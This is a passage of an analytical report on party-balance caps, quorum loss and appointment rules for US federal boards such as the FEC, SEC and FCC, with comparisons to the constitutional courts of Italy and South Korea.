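The Supreme Court took a similarly cautious approach in *Carney v. Adams* (2020), which concerned Delaware's judges. Delaware's constitution limits each party to a bare majority on the state's main courts. On three of those courts, it also required the remaining judges to come from the other major party. This stopped governors from filling the minority seats with friendly independents, as the federal caps allow, but it also excluded anyone who belonged to neither party.

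James Adams, a lawyer who had left the Democratic Party to become an independent, argued that Delaware's rule violated the First Amendment. The Court ruled unanimously that he lacked standing because he had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship. He had not applied for earlier openings when he was eligible as a Democrat, and he had changed his registration shortly before suing. The justices did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. An independent with a record of serious applications would have had a better chance of getting a ruling on that question.

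### What a cap still does

Courts are unlikely to enforce the caps often, so enforcement depends mostly on the Senate. It can refuse to confirm a nominee who would put a party over the limit. It can also withhold confirmation from other nominees until the president agrees to fill the minority seats. Senators have traditionally done this by confirming members of the two parties in pairs.

Pairing nominees from the two parties is only a custom, and Senate Republicans have been willing to abandon it. In April 2025, Democratic senators said their support for Olivia Trusty, a Republican nominee to the FCC, depended on progress on a Democratic nominee, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026). The Senate confirmed Trusty without pairing her with a Democrat.

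Democrats made the same demand over Severs in November 2026 and boycotted the committee meeting that considered her. Republicans voted to advance her anyway. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, said correctly that the law does not require nominees to move in pairs. A Democratic aide said that the committee was still working under rules from the previous Congress, which required at least one minority member to be present. The aide said that it might take a formal ruling on the Senate floor to settle whether the vote had met the quorum.

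Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, placed a hold on Severs's nomination because it had no Democratic counterpart. Republican leaders left her out of a package of 103 nominees they hoped to confirm before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Neenan (2026) reported this in *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package of Trump Nominees* on 2 December.

The SEC nominations have gone more smoothly. On 12 November Trump nominated Kristin Johnson, a Democrat, and Steven Levine, a Republican. He also chose one nominee from each party for the CFTC. The two Democrats were the first he had put forward for either regulator since returning to office. The Senate Banking Committee approved the SEC pair 24 to 0 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026).

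Trump made these nominations nine days after the midterm elections, which suggests that he was preparing for a Democratic Senate. He may also have wanted Democratic votes for a cryptocurrency bill that had failed in September for lack of them. Either way, the SEC's party cap made the bargain easier. Without it, Trump could have nominated two Republicans, and Democrats who wanted a seat could have appealed only to custom.

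After *Slaughter*, though, senators cannot be sure of getting what they bargained for. If the Senate confirms both SEC nominees, Trump can fire Johnson the following week and keep Levine. The SEC would then have three Republicans and no Democrats, which its cap permits. The senators' main remedy would be to reject his later nominees.

This threat is stronger for boards than for most of the government. When a cabinet post falls vacant, the president can usually put an acting official in charge. Bednar and Phillips explain that the law on acting officials excludes multi-member boards, and that only the Export-Import Bank has its own provision for a temporary board. The president can make temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, but senators can prevent that by never adjourning for ten days or more, so a board seat normally stays empty if they refuse to confirm a nominee.

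A party cap also keeps a president who won't appoint anyone from outside their party from filling every seat, which leaves vacancies for a later president. If a Democrat took office in 2029 and the SEC had two Republicans and three vacancies, the new president could appoint a majority without firing anyone. Before *Slaughter* this would have been a considerable advantage, because the alternative was to wait for terms to expire. Now the president could fire the Republicans instead, and would need the Senate to confirm new members in either case.

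Leaving the seats empty creates a more immediate problem for the president, because a small board can easily lose its quorum. If one of the FCC's three members left, the commission would lose its quorum, and Trump would need the Senate to restore it. He is under much less pressure to fill seats at the FTC, where one commissioner would be enough for a quorum.

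## What happens when a board is split evenly between two parties?

Most of the boards described so far have an odd number of seats, so one party can hold a majority even under a party-balance rule. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law in civil cases, has six seats. No more than three members may come from the same party, and most important decisions need four votes. In practice the seats have been divided equally between Democrats and Republicans, although one former member, Steven Walther, called himself an independent.

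*Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025) lists the decisions that need four votes, including making rules, opening investigations, approving enforcement actions, giving campaigns official advice about the law, and starting or defending lawsuits. The president appoints all six members with the Senate's consent, because the Supreme Court struck down an earlier method in which Congress chose most of them. Members serve a single six-year term but can stay on after it ends, and two terms end every other year.

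### Why Congress divided the FEC equally

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal and controversies over presidential campaign fundraising. An election regulator often investigates the governing party's rivals. A party that controlled the regulator could investigate opposing candidates shortly before an election and ignore its own candidates' offenses. Even an investigation that uncovered no offense would cost a campaign money and bring it bad publicity.

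The four-vote rule guards against partisan gamesmanship because a party with three members needs a vote from outside the party. According to a separate opinion from the D.C. Circuit (2019), such gamesmanship is less of a worry because the fourth vote comes from someone who has crossed party lines.

The rule treats the two parties alike but favors inaction, because three members can prevent an investigation but cannot open one.

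### The complaints against Rick Scott

In 2018 End Citizens United, a political action committee (PAC), filed two complaints about Rick Scott, a Republican who was elected to the Senate that year. One alleged that Scott had registered as a candidate too late, and that New Republican PAC had handled money outside the federal limits while he controlled the group. The other alleged that New Republican PAC had coordinated its spending with Scott's campaign, which would have made the spending an illegal contribution.

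On 20 May 2021, when Scott had been a senator for more than two years, the FEC voted on whether there was "reason to believe" that anyone had broken the law. The commission must find that there is before it investigates. The members split three to three and then voted to close the file, so nobody investigated.

End Citizens United sued. When the FEC dismisses a case after a deadlock, courts look at the reasons given by the members who voted no, whom they call the controlling commissioners. In the complaint about Scott's registration, those members had relied on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to decide that a case is not worth pursuing. They cited the cost of an investigation and the commission's backlog. On the coordination complaint, they said there was no reason to believe anyone had broken the law.

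A panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FEC in January 2024. According to the FEC's summary, the panel held that it could not review the use of prosecutorial discretion. The panel could review the decision on coordination, but found nothing unlawful in it. The full court threw out that ruling in October 2024 and agreed to rehear the case. The FEC's summary lists no decision since.

The panel had followed two D.C. Circuit rulings, from 2018 and 2021. Judges Neomi Rao and Patricia Millett disagreed about both rulings when the court declined to rehear the later case (Rao and Millett 2022). Rao argued that courts cannot second-guess an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Millett objected that half of a commission could settle important legal questions and escape review "just by tacking a fleeting reference to prosecutorial discretion" onto its reasons (quoted in Election Law Blog).

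Millett's position is the stronger one when the vote is tied. Courts usually leave such choices to an agency because the agency has made one, but in a deadlock three members have chosen to proceed and three have chosen not to, so the agency as a whole has made no choice. Congress also let complainants challenge dismissals in court, and End Citizens United (2024) argued in its petition for rehearing that this was meant to counter the deadlocks that an even split would predictably cause. If three members can block both the investigation and the lawsuit, the right to sue does little to counter those deadlocks.

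### How often the FEC deadlocks

Estimates of the deadlock rate range from under 5% to well over half, mostly because people count different things. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* counts individual votes on proposed enforcement actions. Split votes made up about 1% of these from 2003 to 2007 and 29% from 2016 to 2019. The total number of votes fell sharply over the period, which would have raised the percentage even if the number of split votes had stayed the same, but that number also rose, from 9 in 2003 to 132 in 2019.

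Three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave Congress different figures, which count cases instead of votes. *Supplemental Responses* covers the 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session from April 2019 and had finished by May 2023. In 289 of them, there was at least one vote in which no position won four supporters. In 64 cases, every vote was split except the one to close the file.

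| What is counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes on proposed enforcement actions (Public Citizen) | 2003–2007 | 1% |
| Split votes on proposed enforcement actions (Public Citizen) | 2016–2019 | 29% |
| Discussed cases with at least one split vote (Cooksey and colleagues) | 2019–2023 | 64% |
| The same, adding cases decided without discussion | 2019–2023 | 47% |
| Discussed cases with only split votes (Cooksey and colleagues) | 2019–2023 | 14% |
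| The same, adding cases decided without discussion | 2019–2023 | 10% |

The three commissioners rightly argued that the 64% figure overstates division. Members sometimes propose a motion they expect to lose, to put their first preference on record, and then agree on a compromise. The commission also settles many cases without discussing them, usually because nobody disagrees.

But the 10% figure probably understates the problem. It leaves out a case where members agreed to dismiss a minor charge but deadlocked on the main one. It also gives a late filing the same weight as a dispute over millions of dollars. Cases that test the limits of the law are likely to divide the parties, so the FEC could rarely settle the most important questions even if its overall deadlock rate is low.

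Vacancies also affect the figures. The FEC had only four members from February 2018 until August 2019, so a single objection could block any action. Of the cases discussed between April and August 2019, 24% had only split votes, compared with 14% in 2021, when the commission had six members.

### How the FEC lost its quorum

The FEC began 2025 with six members. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, left on 20 January to work for Vice President JD Vance. Trump then dismissed the chair, Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, in a letter dated 31 January. Weintraub and several Democratic senators said the dismissal was illegal. *Slaughter* has since made that argument much harder to win.

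The four members who remained after the dismissal were enough for a quorum. The commission lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned on 30 April, the day his term ended, although he could have stayed as a holdover. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left in October to run for Congress in Texas, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

The remaining Republicans at the FTC and the SEC can run their agencies without any Democrats, but the two Democrats at the FEC can do almost nothing. Besides the four-vote rule, the FEC has an internal rule that lets the remaining members approve some administrative business by majority vote when there are fewer than four of them, but not if everyone in the majority belongs to the same party. Garrett notes that this situation seems to have first arisen in October 2025.

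Without a quorum, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) cannot penalize anyone, though its staff still publish campaigns' financial reports and ask about missing data. The commission had no quorum for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, including election day. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. A case that passes that limit is in effect dismissed, without any commissioner having to explain why.

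The Justice Department can still prosecute campaign finance crimes when the FEC deadlocks. This weakens the argument that deadlock protects against partisan enforcement, because the department answers to the president and has no party-balance rule.

### The effort to restore it

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 11 February 2026, more than nine months after the FEC lost its quorum. The Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing on them until November. Republicans controlled both the White House and the Senate throughout, so Democratic obstruction cannot explain most of the delay. Either restoring the quorum was a low priority for Republican leaders, or they did not mind the commission lacking one.

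The midterms changed their incentives. Three days after the election, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" once they took over the Senate. The committee approved both on 1 December in a party-line vote. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December, 299 days after the nominations, on a package of more than 100 nominees that included Stow and Woodson. Confirmation looked likely because Republicans held 53 Senate seats.

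If the nominees were confirmed, the FEC would have two Republicans and two Democrats. It could then act, but only when all four agreed. Trump could again stop it from acting by dismissing one of the Democrats, and any member could do the same by resigning.

When the FEC has only four members, one departure ends its quorum, as happened in both 2019 and 2020. It lost its quorum at the end of August 2019, when Matthew Petersen resigned and left three members. Trainor's arrival in June 2020 restored it, but Caroline Hunter resigned four weeks later. The commission then had no quorum until December, so it could not act for most of the 2020 presidential campaign. Trainor had first been nominated in 2017, and the news site NOTUS counts 976 days between that nomination and his confirmation.

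The Senate ended the 2020 gap by confirming three members on the same day. It confirmed Broussard, the Democrat, by 92 to 4, but the Republicans, Cooksey and Dickerson, by only 50 to 46 and 49 to 47 (Roll Call, *Senate confirms three to FEC, restoring a full slate*, 2020). This filled all six seats on the commission for the first time since February 2017. The 2026 nominees were two Republicans and no Democrat, although two seats would still be vacant after both joined.

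The two gaps in 2019 and 2020 lasted almost 15 months in total. The current one had lasted 19 months by early December 2026, longer than any before it.

### Protection or paralysis?

At a House hearing in 2023, Democrats called for changes to the FEC's membership, while Republicans defended its deadlocks as part of the design, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023).

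The defense of even splits has become stronger since *Slaughter*. A president can now fire every FEC member from the other party, but the three members left could not open an investigation. The president can therefore disable the commission but cannot easily turn it against opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* notes that some longtime critics of the deadlocks have come to value bipartisan enforcement.

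The protection has a gap because the law does not reserve three seats for the opposition. A president could try to add a friendly independent to three members of the president's own party, as George W. Bush did at the Commission on Civil Rights. The Senate would have to confirm the independent, so the danger is greatest when one party controls both the presidency and the Senate.

Critics reply that the split protects lawbreakers as well as innocent candidates. CREW's *FEC's failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged*, a summary of a brief by a Washington watchdog group, argues that half the commission has a "superpower" to block any case. Deadlocks can also change what campaigns do. Lawyers from both parties have told clients that a three-to-three split comes close to official policy, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Nick Confessore in the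 NYT on FEC 3-3 splits*. If three members repeatedly refuse to investigate a practice, campaigns learn they can probably get away with it, even though the commission never voted to allow it.

These effects are hard to weigh against each other because nobody can count the partisan investigations that the four-vote rule has prevented, while the backlog is easy to count. An even split is a poor way to protect both parties equally if they disagree about enforcement itself. When one party wants strict campaign finance rules and the other wants loose ones, a tie gives the second party much of what it wants, whoever is accused.

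### The default outcome decides who benefits

An even split favors the side that prefers what happens when the board fails to decide. Suppose three of six members want to investigate a campaign, and each of the other three has an independent 10% chance of joining them. If the investigation needs four votes, it goes ahead about 27% of the time. Now suppose the board is divided the same way, but staff can open the investigation and four votes are needed to stop it. If the three opponents all vote to stop it and each supporter has an independent 10% chance of joining them, the investigation goes ahead about 73% of the time.

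Vacancies make the default outcome more likely when the required number of votes stays fixed. If each side has two members and an investigation needs four votes, both opponents would have to change their minds, and the chance of an investigation falls to 1%.

The International Trade Commission, which helps decide whether the United States puts duties on unfairly priced or subsidized imports, has six seats and, like the FEC, allows no more than three members from one party. But under the Tariff Act, if its members divide equally over whether such imports are harming a US industry, the tie counts as a finding of harm. A US steelmaker seeking duties on foreign steel therefore needs three of the six votes, and the importer needs four to stop the case. At the FEC, a complaint needs four votes to proceed, so three are enough to block it.

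The default can also change within one dispute. When someone sues the FEC for dismissing a complaint, the commission needs four votes to defend itself, so members who wanted to investigate can block a defense by withholding their votes. This may be what happened in the Scott case. The FEC did not appear in court until March 2024, two and a half years after End Citizens United sued, as the group noted in its brief to the full court (2024). New Republican PAC joined the case to defend the dismissal.

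A complainant who wins such a suit may be able to sue the alleged offender directly. Giffords, a gun-safety group, sued the FEC in 2019 for failing to act on its complaints about spending by the National Rifle Association (NRA). Giffords won and could then sue the NRA's affiliates. The NRA later tried to overturn that judgment, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September 2026 because the NRA had not been a party to the original case, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026).

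## Who may choose board members under the US Constitution?

Congress originally divided the power to choose the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Of the members who took office in 1975, the president chose two, the Speaker of the House two, and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a senior member of the majority party, two. No appointer could pick both members from the same party, and both chambers had to confirm all six. This arrangement prevented any president from choosing a majority of the commission, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional within a year, in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976).

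The Appointments Clause limits who may appoint "Officers of the United States". The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers". Who may fill a seat on a federal board therefore depends on whether the member is an officer and, if so, whether the member is a principal or an inferior officer.

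### Does the post carry significant federal authority?

An officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains. In 1879 the Supreme Court decided that a doctor who examined pensioners at the pension office's request was not an officer, because the work was occasional. A board seat with a fixed term is still a continuing position, because the next member takes over the same duties.

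Significant authority includes making binding rules, enforcing the law and judging disputes. Officials can be officers even if their decisions aren't final. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges were officers because they ran hearings much as trial judges do, even though the commission could review their decisions. Giving advice is usually not enough. In 2026 a federal appeals court reasoned that a regional fishery council did not have significant authority when it proposed plans that the commerce secretary could reject for any reason.

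A new law can turn advisers into officers, as happened with the members of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends health screenings and other preventive care. Its recommendations had no legal force until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required private insurers to cover some of the recommended services at no charge to patients. This gave the members significant authority, although their job was still to make recommendations.

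The Supreme Court has not decided whether a board that only awards grants or signs contracts has significant authority. In *Buckley*, however, it treated deciding which candidates qualified for public money as a significant duty. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2007 that signing contracts for the government counts as significant authority.

### Does a senior official supervise the members?

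The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that inferior officers are those whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises to some degree. The Court held that civilian judges on a Coast Guard appeals court were inferior officers, even though no single superior fully controlled their work. A senior official supervised their procedures and could remove them from the court without giving a reason, and a higher court within the executive branch could review their rulings.

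In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that administrative patent judges had too much power for inferior officers. The commerce secretary had appointed them, and no superior in the executive branch could change their decisions to cancel a patent. The Court left the judges in place but stopped enforcing a provision that had kept the director of the patent office from reviewing their decisions. The director had to have the power to review these decisions but did not have to review every one.

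In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court applied the same reasoning to the Preventive Services Task Force. An employer and others argued that the task force's members were principal officers and needed Senate confirmation. The Court disagreed, because the health secretary could dismiss members at will and could block their recommendations before they took effect. It did not require the secretary to have the power to compel recommendations as well, and it did not decide whether the power to dismiss members would have been enough on its own.

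These cases limit how independent a board can be if someone other than the president and the Senate appoints its members. FTC and SEC commissioners have no superior except the president, so they are principal officers. A department's head can choose the members of a board inside the department, but a senior official generally needs the power to overrule that board. The Court suggested in *Braidwood* that this power might be enough by itself to make the members inferior officers, since it had treated the patent judges as inferior officers even though they could be dismissed only for cause.

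The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this standard when it advised against enforcing the Foreign Service Grievance Board's final say over diplomats' complaints. The secretary of state appoints the board's members for two-year terms from candidates chosen by the agencies the board oversees, and can remove them only for cause. Yet the board could order the secretary to reinstate a senior diplomat he had dismissed, which the office considered unlawful under *Arthrex*.

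### Who may appoint an inferior officer?

Congress must pass a law to move an inferior officer's appointment away from the president and the Senate, but the law's wording can be loose. *Braidwood* concerned a 1999 law that said only that the director of a health research agency should "convene" the task force. The Court read this as a power to appoint, which an earlier reorganization had transferred to the health secretary. Three justices dissented.

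A board can be the head of a department. The SEC's commissioners, acting together, can appoint the agency's inferior officers, so whoever controls a commission also controls some appointments below it. A department head cannot delegate the power to appoint to a subordinate, but other people can search for candidates and recommend one. In 1867 the Supreme Court accepted the appointment of a clerk whom an assistant treasurer had chosen, because the treasury secretary had approved the choice.

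Outsiders can also advise on posts that need Senate confirmation. In 1952, the American Bar Association, a private organization of lawyers, began advising presidents on candidates for federal judgeships. Such advice does not violate the Appointments Clause if the president makes the final choice.

### Why congressional leaders cannot choose members

In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court held that the four FEC members chosen by congressional leaders were not validly appointed, because the Speaker and the president pro tempore are neither courts nor heads of departments. The appointments of the president's two nominees were also flawed, because the House as well as the Senate had confirmed them. The justices found support in the drafting of the Constitution. An early version let the Senate appoint ambassadors and Supreme Court judges, but the final version let it only approve or reject the president's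 choices.

Defenders of the FEC argued that a president seeking reelection should not choose everyone who enforces campaign finance law. The Court found this worry reasonable but replied that candidates running against sitting members of Congress might equally fear a commission that favored those members. The reply had some force, because congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting commissioners.

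The Court let the existing commission continue to collect, publish and investigate information, because a congressional committee could do the same. The commission could no longer make rules, issue official advice, decide who qualified for public money or sue. The justices left its past decisions in force and gave Congress 30 days to set up a new appointment system. The FEC's list of past members shows that some of the original commissioners were reappointed in May 1976, so changing the appointment method did not require replacing all of them.

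Congress later tried to keep some control over Washington's two main airports after transferring them to a regional authority. It created a review board of nine members of Congress, eight of them from particular committees, and gave it the power to veto the authority's decisions. The authority's directors appointed the board's members, but only from lists supplied by congressional leaders, which could contain as few names as there were seats. The Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991) because Congress in practice controlled its membership.

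Congress then removed the requirement that board members sit in Congress, but congressional leaders still nominated the candidates. Few people except current and former members of the relevant committees met the new qualifications. The directors could ask for more names, but a long vacancy could stop the authority from using some of its powers. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit rejected the revised board too, and the board was later abolished. *Congressional Power Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the limits on direct appointment by Congress also apply to indirect methods, and these rulings fit that argument.

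*The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (Dellinger 2000), a Justice Department memorandum first issued in 1996, describes two standards that help to explain the cases. First, Congress may not give executive or judicial power to itself, its members or its agents. Second, a law that burdens another branch without giving Congress such power is easier to defend, and may fail only if it prevents that branch from doing its constitutional job. A court is therefore more likely to object to a board seat that the Speaker fills than to one reserved for an engineer.

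In *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund*, decided in October 1993, the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could not place its agents on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), even as non-voting members. Two officials of Congress, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, had held non-voting seats on the commission since 1975. The court reasoned that their presence alone could influence the other members. Because of those two seats, the FEC lost on appeal a $40,000 penalty it had won against the National Rifle Association and its political fund over corporate contributions.

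The Supreme Court dismissed the FEC's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it has never ruled on non-voting seats. The FEC removed the two officials and continued with six members. Congress can still question commissioners at hearings, write to them and control their budget, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it cannot give its own staff seats on the commission, even non-voting ones.

These cases also show that an unlawful appointment can endanger a board's decisions. In *Buckley*, the Court let the FEC's earlier actions stand, but in *Lucia* it ordered a new hearing before a different official. A company that objects promptly to an adjudicator's appointment may therefore get a new hearing. However, the Court suggested that the same board might rehear the case if the defect affected the whole board and no substitute existed.

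### When can Congress supply a list of candidates?

A list limits a president less when it contains more names than seats. If leaders supply nine names for nine seats, only one set of members is possible, while six names for three seats allow 20. A list also matters less if the president can ask for more names or appoint someone who isn't on it.

The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, is the best-known example of an official chosen with the help of a congressional list. When the post is vacant, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people to the president, who can ask for more names. The Senate must confirm the nominee. This process is easier to defend than the airport board's lists because the president has a real choice and the Comptroller General mainly helps Congress examine spending.

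In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not have the role Congress had given him in ordering automatic budget cuts, because this was an executive power and Congress could remove him. *Slaughter* does not threaten the office's auditing work, since the Court wrote in that case that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. But the recommendation system used for the Comptroller General would be much harder to defend for a board that regulates companies, especially if the president had to choose from the list.

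Most members of the Puerto Rico oversight board must be chosen from binding lists, but the ruling that upheld their appointments is weak evidence on whether such lists are allowed for federal offices. Congress created the board to manage the territory's debt crisis. The president appoints seven of its eight members and must take six of them from lists prepared by congressional leaders. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius* (2020), the Court upheld the appointments, even though the Senate had not confirmed the members, because they were not federal officers. They controlled Puerto Rico's budget and represented it in its bankruptcy, so their duties were mainly local.

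This reasoning did not depend on the old rule that *Slaughter* overturned, so it probably still holds for territorial boards. It would not help Congress impose the same lists on a national regulator. Congress also cannot avoid the Appointments Clause just by declaring that a board is not a federal agency. The law creating the Puerto Rico board included such a declaration, but the Court looked at what the members did.

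Presidents may also decline to follow restrictions they consider unconstitutional. In 1992 George H. W. Bush signed a law creating a scholarship foundation but said he would treat the law's qualifications for trustees, including party affiliation, as advice. Courts have decided few cases about such limits. Congress can set reasonable qualifications for an office, but the more closely they describe one person, the more they resemble an appointment by Congress.

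### Judges as members and as appointers

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for punishing federal crimes, must include at least three federal judges. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). At the time, the president had to consider six judges recommended by the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, before choosing the three. The challenger argued that serving beside people who were not judges would damage the judiciary. The Court disagreed because sentencing is part of the courts' work and judges know a great deal about it. It also thought the recommendations might discourage the president from using the appointments for political purposes.

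The president appointed all the commission's voting members with the Senate's consent, so *Slaughter* does not undermine the method of appointment. *Mistretta* gives weaker support for putting judges on a trade or communications regulator, whose work is much less like a court's.

*Slaughter* also makes it doubtful that a judge's life tenure would protect the judge's seat on an executive board. The dissenters cited the Sinking Fund Commission, created in 1790 to buy back government debt, and the Mint Board, created in 1792, as early boards with some independence. Most of the boards' members were cabinet secretaries, but the chief justice sat on both and the vice president sat on the Sinking Fund Commission. The president could not dismiss either official from their main job.

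The majority answered that the president could still have removed the chief justice and the vice president from the boards. The dissent objected that he could not have chosen another chief justice or vice president to fill the empty seat. The majority saw no constitutional problem with this, because the president would be responsible for the remaining members. An official from another branch might therefore still be able to sit on an executive board, but would be no harder to remove than any other member. The examples give little support to seats for congressional staff, since the majority denied that these examples showed Congress could transfer the president's power to someone else.

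Courts can also choose officials, but only inferior officers. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld a law that let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior executive officials. The Court considered the counsel an inferior officer partly because the job covered one investigation and ended with it. It held that judges could appoint such a prosecutor because appointing one was compatible with the normal work of courts.

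*Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison*, but *Morrison* is a less secure model than it once was. Since *Edmond*, the Court has mainly considered whether a superior supervises the officer, and the independent counsel in *Morrison* had wide freedom and protection from dismissal. The *Slaughter* majority also treated the decision to sue as a power that Congress cannot separate from the executive branch. A court could still appoint a supervised official whose work was suited to judicial selection, but not the members of the FTC or FEC, because they are principal officers.

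### State governors and Federal Reserve Banks

In *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning Council* (1986), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a council chosen by state governors. Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington had formed the council with Congress's permission, and each governor appointed two members. The council planned the region's electricity supply, and home builders challenged its energy-saving standards for new buildings. The court held that the members were not federal officers because they served under state law and an agreement between the states.

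*Slaughter* does not directly overturn the ruling, because the ruling did not rely on *Humphrey's Executor*. But the council's plan also guides the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity. A challenger could argue that council members, whom the president can neither appoint nor dismiss, are helping to direct executive power. The argument would be strongest if Bonneville had to follow the plan. The 2026 fishery decision suggests it would be safer for the council to make proposals that a federal official can reject.

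The presidents of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks come closer to being appointed by private parties. Each bank has nine directors. The six who do not represent commercial banks choose its president, and the Board of Governors in Washington must approve the choice. Seven governors and five of these presidents vote on interest rates. In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that these five are inferior officers and that their appointments are lawful. It relied on the principle that a department head can approve someone others have selected, as in the 1867 case about the clerk.

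This explanation still works after *Slaughter*, but it depends on the governors' power over the bank presidents. No superior can reverse an interest-rate vote, so the case for treating the presidents as inferior officers rests largely on the governors' power to dismiss them. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court left open whether that power would be enough by itself. Vacancies are also a problem, because with only four governors in office, five bank presidents could outvote them. The Court has not ruled on these appointments, and it might accept an arrangement here that it would reject elsewhere because it respects the history of the national banks.

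States follow their own constitutions when they fill their boards, including any they create to oversee AI. Some of these constitutions may let legislative leaders appoint members directly, a method Congress could not use for a federal regulator. The table below covers only appointments under federal law.

| Who appoints | Kind of post | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| President with Senate consent | Principal officers, including FTC and SEC commissioners | Required |
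| President alone, department head or court | Inferior officers | Lawful if Congress authorizes it |
| Congressional leaders | Posts with executive power | Unlawful under *Buckley* |
| Congressional leaders | Posts that only gather information for Congress | Lawful under *Buckley* |
| Congress, by giving its own officials non-voting seats | Boards with executive power | Unlawful in the D.C. Circuit; no Supreme Court ruling |
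| Airport directors, from binding congressional lists | Review board with federal power | Unlawful under the 1991 airports ruling |
| President, from binding congressional lists | Territorial board with mainly local duties | Upheld in *Aurelius* |
| President with Senate consent, after congressional recommendations | Comptroller General | In use; safest for work that helps Congress |
| President with Senate consent, after considering judges' recommendations | Judicial seats on the Sentencing Commission | Upheld in *Mistretta* |
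| State governors | Regional council formed by states | Upheld by the Ninth Circuit; less certain if its plan binds a federal agency |
| Reserve Bank directors with the Board of Governors' approval | Reserve Bank presidents | Lawful according to the Office of Legal Counsel; no Supreme Court ruling |

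## Does dividing appointments among branches protect constitutional courts?

The US Congress cannot let its leaders appoint members of a regulator, but many other countries let parliament appoint judges to the constitutional court, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution. Hernández-Huerta (2023), in a review of Lydia Brashear Tiede's *Judicial Vetoes*, reports that 68 of the 130 constitutional or supreme courts that can review laws in this way use a mixed system, in which different branches of government choose different judges.

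The US Senate can reject a president's nominee, but the institutions in a mixed system cannot veto one another's choices, so each can appoint partisans. The court is then balanced only if those partisans come from different sides.

### Italy

Italy's Constitutional Court has fifteen judges. Parliament elects five, the president of the republic chooses five, and judges of the country's three highest courts elect the other five. Candidates must be senior judges, law professors or lawyers with at least twenty years' experience, according to the Constitutional Court's *The Structure of the Court*.

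Each judge on Italy's Constitutional Court serves a single nine-year term. If one leaves early, the institution that chose that judge picks a successor for a full nine years, whereas a replacement at the FTC serves only the rest of the term. The court's seats now open at different times only because some judges left early, and this staggering could disappear again. Caruso and Faraguna (2024) warn that vacancies are bunching into increasingly large groups. Judges who join at the same time will also leave at the same time nine years later, unless some leave early.

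The governing majority usually cannot fill parliament's five seats alone, because candidates need two thirds of the votes in the first three ballots and three fifths after that. This requirement once helped delay the filling of four seats for more than 400 days, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. The court needs at least eleven judges to function, so any of the three sources could stop the court's work by leaving all five of its own seats empty. The president normally chooses judges who balance parliament's choices, but a president could abandon this custom.

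### South Korea

South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine justices, who serve six-year terms and can be reappointed. The National Assembly, the chief justice of the Supreme Court and the president each select three. The country adopted this system to keep the three branches in balance, according to I-CONnect's *Developments in South Korean Constitutional Law*. Jeon (2024), in *A Critical Review on Composition of the Constitutional Court of Korea*, objects that each branch acts alone instead of cooperating with the others. Jeon is especially critical of the chief justice's role, because one person chooses a third of the court without any check. In Italy, senior judges vote to fill the judiciary's seats on the constitutional court.

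South Korea's president formally appoints all nine justices of the Constitutional Court but has no right to refuse the six whom others select. This formality dates from a period of authoritarian rule. Under the 1960 constitution, the president would have appointed only three justices to a planned constitutional court, but a military coup in 1961 ended that system before the court existed. The 1972 constitution, which removed most limits on the president, created a nine-member constitutional committee and had the president appoint every member. When the country became a democracy in 1987, its new constitution kept this method for the Constitutional Court.

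### The impeachment of President Yoon

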